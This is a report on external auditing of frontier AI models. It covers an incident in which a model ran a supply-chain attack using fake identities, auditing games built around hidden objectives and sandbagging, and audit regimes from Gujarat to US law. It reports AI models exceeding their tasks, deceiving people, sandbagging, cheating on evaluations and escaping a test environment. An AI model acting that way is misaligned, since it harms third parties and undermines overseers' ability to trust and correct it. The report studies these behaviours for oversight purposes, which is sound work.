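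An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 about its situation would have wrongly predicted restraint. *Strangers to Themselves* found a less serious form of this weakness in models' predictions of their own behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to answer questions about harm correctly without having the same effect on its conduct during long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

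### Reasons that favoured the attack

The model's arguments show the same problem. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human programmers who use Claude also keep such files, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

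Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so poor reasoning ability does not explain them. Carelessness alone should have produced some errors in the opposite direction. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

That conclusion relies heavily on what the models wrote, and a chain of thought may not reflect the real cause of a model's behaviour. The replays also really were simulated, so a model that realised this would have been right to say that nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason, but they consider their findings on Mythos 5 sound.

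Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Testing 100 other scenarios

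Järviniemi and colleagues measured how common the behaviour was by giving eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason given in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
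|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column helps to predict behaviour in other settings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. It might behave worse where an attack is easier.

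The researchers built the scenarios to resemble the incident and switched off the usual cyber safeguards, so the rates do not estimate how often these models would attack someone in ordinary use. Astra's figure is especially hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it described the results of its actions as fabricated. It may have attacked only because it had detected that nothing was real, although the attack was still outside its instructions.

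The newest Claude models may have behaved well because they had recognised the test. They considered that they might be in a test of their alignment much more often than their predecessor, Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has said that its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said that its surroundings were simulated, but the maintainer was real.

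### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic published its own investigation on 23 October, the same day as the Institute. The company examined the supply-chain attack in detail, along with the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its task, and called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had commercial reasons to play the incident down, so its agreement with the Institute makes the findings somewhat more credible.

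Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ on whether later models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Anthropic sells those models, which makes it harder to separate its judgement on this question from its interest. The Institute's data can't show which explanation is right.

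Anthropic has also investigated four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. During these incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The model had much better grounds for a mistaken belief in these cases than Mythos 5 had in the Institute's test.

The two investigations were not fully independent. The Institute and Anthropic discussed their findings as they worked, under terms that let a few researchers on each side read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones. The Institute is also giving the transcripts to METR for a separate review, but METR has ties to both organizations. It is a partner of the Institute and receives free model access from Anthropic, according to its website.

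### What the companies consider good practice

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described its members' approach to outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), which lists three purposes. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, check its claims by different methods, or contribute expertise that the developer lacks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit the first purpose, and its pilot is closer to the second.

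The Forum is much more cautious about access than METR. It describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal safety work, not a replacement. Under its approach, the developer chooses when to bring assessors in and how deep they go, and assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". That may be enough to repeat a particular test, where both sides know in advance what the assessor needs. But METR was looking for problems the companies might not have identified, so it could hardly have specified beforehand the minimum it would need. METR's October assessment used internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and a company reading the Forum's rule strictly could have withheld all of it.

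OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) deals mainly with the quality of the tests. It asks evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports, describe the harness (the tools, instructions and other software around the model), and report how much computing the model could use. In one set of the Institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. As with Naptime, a low score may be due more to the set-up than to the model.

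OpenAI also asks evaluators to check whether a model earned its score without cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results suggested it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR excluded the runs in which the model cheated, the estimate fell to about six hours. Evaluators often need the chain of thought to detect cheating, and OpenAI has shared it with METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the July incident at all without it. Seeing the chain of thought is still less than white-box access, which would let evaluators inspect a model's internal workings.

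The playbook covers tests of capabilities and safeguards, but a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or propensities. METR's pilot and the Institute's replays were both mainly about these subjects, so evaluators have had to develop their own methods.

Neither document specifies who may redact a finding or stop its publication. OpenAI wants detailed reports "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but doesn't say who decides what counts as one. The Forum says that rules for sharing findings while protecting commercial secrets still need to be written. Until they are, each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms with a company that can refuse to take part.

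## How access changes what an auditor finds

Outside evaluators keep asking AI companies for deeper access because they expect it to help them find more. Researchers have tested this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors with different levels of access to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score the auditors, which nobody can do for METR's reviews inside real companies.

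### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique introduced in this exercise makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant.

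*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send messages and read replies failed. This result fits the case for deeper access but is weak evidence for it. If four equally skilled teams had the same access and one failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was this team. The failing team may also have been less skilled. And because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison cannot show which of the two a company should share.

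### A game about hidden ability

In a later game, one team gained wider access partway through. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged on some tests, and the other three were harmless. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead auditors who treat anything strange as suspicious.

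A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers. In phase one it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In phase two it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

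| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team's answer counted as right only if it put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for a harmless model. This rule probably made the team exaggerate its confidence. The team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the totals are weak evidence about the value of access.

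After phase one, the blue team wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. In phase two, it trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and Cedar's scores jumped across several tests. The same method would have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on those tasks rose by 35 percentage points. The team never trained Yew, so it never cleared the model, although Yew was just a padded copy of the small model the team had been given as a trusted reference.

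The team also had useful evidence in phase one that it did not act on. The probes consistently indicated deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to overrule its reading of the transcripts. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem for audits of real companies, asking how anyone can make sure the results are useful now that several leading companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. The blue team's access to Cedar's internals would have been useful only if the team had already known how far to trust its probes.

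Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, but it also raised some harmless models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do could therefore train it first and then measure it, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbaggers may resist this training better than Cedar and Oak did, because the red team built the underperformance into those two models directly.

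### AI auditors with different tools

Games with human teams are too small and expensive to settle much, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

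| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

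The top three tools are black-box, meaning they use only inputs and outputs. But an auditor can't use them through an ordinary chat service, because these services don't let users control the exact text that the model continues.

White-box tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit. On models with stronger training against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. The honesty tool hurt results the most, because it often made models admit to faults they did not have and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

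These results seem to contradict Anthropic's game, but no auditor in AuditBench could read the training data. Some of the best black-box tools worked by getting the model to reproduce that data. One model, for instance, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor made it write the user's side of conversations, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then found the favouritism in 14 of 16 investigations, and none of the white-box tools helped. An auditor with access to the training data might have learned of the favouritism by reading it there.

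Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two public collections of models with planted behaviours and found that the training had damaged some of the models. Among 19 models, one white-box tool worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. A tool's score and any comparison between black-box and white-box access therefore depend partly on the method used to plant the behaviour.

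### When queries are enough

For some models, an auditor needs only the predictions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from a large stroke trial to predict whether patients would die or become dependent on others. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and mixed these with eight clean ones. GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit patient data and read the predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Giving it the weights of two clean models barely improved its description of them.

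The auditor also raised many doubtful alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the further problems and planted flaws it reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital that audits a vendor's risk score this way would still have to verify each finding. A simple script written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24, so a hospital that knows which flaws to look for may not need an AI auditor.

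These models take only 25 inputs, so an auditor can vary each one and see how the output changes. A language model accepts almost any text, so no set of queries can cover its possible inputs in the same way.

Goyal and colleagues measured how the value of access depends on the question an auditor is trying to answer. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, number of queries and access to the target model. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries helped much more than access to the model's internals, because the answer depends only on the model's outputs.

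Access mattered far more when the company might be cheating. In this test, a dishonest company sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance at detecting this (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries they made. Seeing the score behind each decision raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output) added about 0.11 more. The target models were tiny, with five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to large ones. But a company would find it harder to fake a whole set of matching internal signals for a large model than to change one answer.

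The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models. Almost all of the gain came from seeing the hidden layer closest to the output. With 100 transcripts and that layer, the auditors reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the 3,000 transcripts and the layer, they reached 0.98. A company might therefore be able to give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing only a small part of a model's internals.

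Auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind of lie, they did worse with more access. A real auditor doesn't know in advance how a model will lie, so the lower score is probably a better guide to how well a real audit would work.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

Auditors need different kinds of access to check different claims. The table gives an example of each kind and a reason the check might still mislead.

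| Access | Claim an auditor could check | Why the check might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The released product refuses to help make weapons | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Chain of thought | The model failed a task because it lacked the skill | The written reasoning may leave out the real cause |
| A version without safeguards | The model could not give dangerous help even if someone bypassed its safeguards | The auditor's prompts may not bring out its full ability |
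| Weights and internals | Further training does not bring out a hidden skill | Probes and similar tools raise false alarms |
| Training data | The company removed texts about dangerous pathogens | The model may have learned the same facts elsewhere |
| Company records | The company ran the tests it promised before deciding to release | The records may be incomplete |

An auditor who cannot read a model's chain of thought often cannot tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. OpenAI's researchers found that auditing without the chain of thought also makes counts of misbehaviour somewhat less accurate. Access to a version without safeguards also helps an auditor distinguish refusal from inability, because a filter can make a dangerous model look incapable.

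Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need white-box access because models are becoming more aware of when they are being evaluated. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the concern is reasonable, since outputs alone cannot show whether a model is only pretending to behave well. Results from the sandbagging game suggest that white-box access will not solve the problem until auditors have tools they can trust.

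A company can also give auditors its records but not access to the model. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that in the only outside investigation, three METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could study what it had done but not test whether it would do it again.

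### Access levels and assurance levels

An audit report that describes the auditor's access only as "black-box" leaves out a lot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing separately what access evaluators have to the model, what information they have about it, and how much time they have. It then combines model access and information into three access levels.

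| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large improvement in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A leap in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view of a model's internals, such as the probability of each word, or lets them train the model on their own examples. White-box access adds a full view of the internals and complete control over the training. Exposing Cedar required only training on an example, so an evaluator with grey-box access (AL2) could do it without holding the weights.

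The information covers training data, the set-up of the released product, the company's own test results and its safety measures. For test results, an evaluator with the minimal level may get only a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once told METR, for example, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator would read the full internal reports and could judge whether they contradicted its findings.

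The access levels are still broad. Charnock and colleagues class the raw chain of thought and model versions without safeguards as black-box, so an evaluator with both and an evaluator with neither could each report AL1 access. A reader would need to know which methods the evaluator could use.

Time limits what evaluators can do with their access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The blue team had 80 hours of training access, about three working days for the whole team, to divide among five models, and missed Oak as a result.

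Giving auditors more time can create a different problem, because the company may keep changing the model while they test it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the outside findings on both the snapshots and the final version. This is a sensible safeguard, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of the final version unless they can test that version themselves.

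*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

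Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now, so even a good audit today assumes that the company is not seriously misleading the auditor. This assumption matters most when the company has the most to hide, and Goyal and colleagues' cheating test suggests that an auditor who sees only outputs could do little to check it.

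An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about a model's filters, for example, would lapse once the company replaced them.

### The case against wide access

Giving auditors deep access puts a company's most expensive work at risk. The worst case is theft of the model's weights, because the company could not recall a stolen copy and the thief could remove the model's safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that remote evaluations give hackers, including those working for governments, another way to break in.

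An auditor could do harm without taking the model's weights. The probabilities a model gives to each word can reveal details of its size and design. If an auditor's notes on how to defeat a safety filter leaked, they would help criminals. An auditor with bad intentions could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several companies may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

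Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can manage most of these risks. The main safeguard is structured access, in which the auditor runs tests through a controlled interface and the weights never leave the developer's servers. The company can also log everything the auditor does, close accounts automatically when the work ends and require confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. The auditor would then need a way to check that the summary was fair.

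More ambitious methods use cryptography or protected hardware to let an auditor verify a result without seeing the secret information behind it. Charnock and colleagues say these methods still need to become faster and easier to use before anyone can rely on them for large models.

The objection is weaker for some kinds of access than for others. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary paid access to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation, so some of the risk exists without any auditors. Other industries also share secrets with inspectors. Tlaie and Farrell note that EU law already gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code. But the most capable AI models might help someone make a biological weapon, which a platform's source code could not do, so stricter controls are reasonable for those models.

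Safeguards also take staff time, and the people who understand a model best are usually busy preparing its release. Companies could save time by following a common standard instead of negotiating each evaluation separately.

Auditors also have secrets to protect. A company that can read an auditor's questions could train its next model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements neglect evaluators' privacy, which makes it harder to trust their independence and results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic says outside evaluators use a connection that does not store their content. On-site work protects the company better, but it may let the company monitor more closely what the auditor is looking for.

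### What the EU Code means by "appropriate"

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or "other more innovative processes". The Code is more specific about time and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

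The Code does not list the kinds of access that count as appropriate or say when a company must offer each one. A company and an evaluator could therefore disagree about whether the evaluator should have access to a new model's internals. Charnock and colleagues believe their three access levels correspond to the Code's three standards, with AL1 as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more innovative. The European Commission could interpret the standards differently.

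If their interpretation is right, a company could meet the Code's lowest standard with black-box access and minimal information, even for a model much more capable than its last. The standards may rise as companies offer more access and information. But best practice depends on what companies do, so the companies that have to meet the standard also help set it, and they have little reason to be the first to raise it.

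## Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor with deep access may still be lenient with a company that chose it, pays it and can replace it next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed the auditors' terms of work and then measured the pollution independently.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

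- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter earned about $700.

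The table compares the auditors' reports with the repeat measurements. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings reported as just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings really just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

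Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the dust readings were over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

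The plants with assigned auditors also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues have evidence that those readings were genuine.

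The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business even with some repeat measurements.

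The old system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm for false reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so an auditor who took every reading at the average price would have lost money.

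In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, and plants again pay them, but at a fixed price. They can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The experiment did not test this version of the reforms.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest exists in other industries. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

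AI companies could copy the payment rules fairly easily by paying into a shared fund that set evaluators' fees in advance, so that no evaluator earned more for a favourable report. Random assignment would be harder to copy. In the first year in Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the study area, all certified for the same kind of audit. Far fewer organisations can assess an advanced AI model, and one that specialises in biological weapons may know little about hacking. The fund would have to pick evaluators at random within each specialism, and some specialisms might have only two or three.

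An AI auditor's work is also harder to check. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney about ten days later with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator could similarly repeat a narrow measurement, such as how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, if the company kept that version of the model. But METR's judgement that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment does not rest on a single measurement that someone could repeat. An oversight body could instead occasionally give auditors a model with a planted flaw, as in the auditing games, and base part of their pay on whether they find it.

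Changing who pays would remove only part of an AI company's influence over its evaluator. A pollution auditor needs little more than entry to the plant, whereas an AI evaluator needs the company's models, records and hours of staff time. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic but still depended on the company's cooperation.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten. More honest AI audits may change companies' behaviour much less if nobody has similar powers to act on the findings.

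### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, is one of the few AI audit laws with a record to examine. It forbids employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer commissions the audit and, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), must publish a summary on its website before using the tool.

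The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If a tool recommends 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires an audit, a published summary and notices to applicants, so an employer can comply with it even if the ratio is poor. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The city's rules leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify how the auditor should get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A tool might score men and women equally while the recruiters who use its scores favour men, and an audit of the tool alone would miss this.

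Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a study that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit ignored the rules, decided they didn't apply or used no such tool, so the count doesn't show how many employers broke the law.

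In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the responsible city agency had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the agency had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

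In Gujarat, the main problem was that auditors filed false reports. New York's review found that employers could skip their obligations without the agency noticing, a more basic problem that better rules on auditors' independence would not have fixed.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, argues in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that New York City appears to have drawn the law too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much. CDT treats this as a warning that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk and the harms that affect people most. Such a system could even protect AI companies more than the public, for instance if a company used a narrow audit to reassure customers about risks that nobody had examined.

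### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Under the accord, companies should have four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

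*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee.

A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before the company itself has written the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. Stan notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company that signed a contract on 31 December would meet the deadline even if the auditor reported nothing for a year.

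In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Customers might then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

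Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of audits. Schellman, as the article discloses, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Research groups such as METR might find those rules harder to meet. The gaps Desai identifies are real despite this interest. Desai also accepts that auditing experience alone does not qualify a firm to judge how a model behaves.

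### State and federal audit rules

An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, requires large developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised on the wording of the law, so it is not neutral.

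The same law requires developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. This gives auditors something definite to check, which the accord does not yet do. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company that makes vague promises could pass more easily than one that makes strict ones. The law also leaves developers to arrange their own audits, as Gujarat's original system did.

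Two other states have focused on who may carry out audits. California passed one law to create a public register of AI auditors and bar anyone not on it from offering audits, and another to develop standards for auditors. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. These measures could exclude incompetent firms, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified and still competed for business by being lenient.

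Congress has not passed a comparable requirement. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing support for outside assessment among lawmakers and companies, but little agreement about the main risks or how they might arise. According to the AI news outlet Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

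- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would not depend on the companies they evaluate for business, as the auditors did in Gujarat, where that dependence corrupted the audits. They might face political pressure instead. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence.

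### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and the leaders of several other companies called for the same. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation, responded on 18 September with an open letter signed by more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions.

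1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or give it other significant business, and no payment should depend on its findings. The evaluator should control what it writes and disclose possible conflicts.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
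3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the board. Companies may redact findings only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
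5. **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Companies may withhold sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter calls for conditions like these to become standard, with someone enforcing them. Its example is AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations. Early adopters of AEF-1 include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. The letter also cites METR's report on four AI companies as an early use of it. In that pilot, however, each company could redact any non-public information about itself, a broader right than the letter would allow. An evaluation can therefore use AEF-1 without meeting all five conditions.

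The letter leaves companies to choose their evaluators. The fourth condition would protect an evaluator's income after a critical report, but the company could still invite someone else next time. An evaluator that wanted to be invited back would have some of the same reasons to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors, even if the company didn't pay it. Several signatories lead organisations that do evaluations, so they have an interest in companies commissioning more evaluations.

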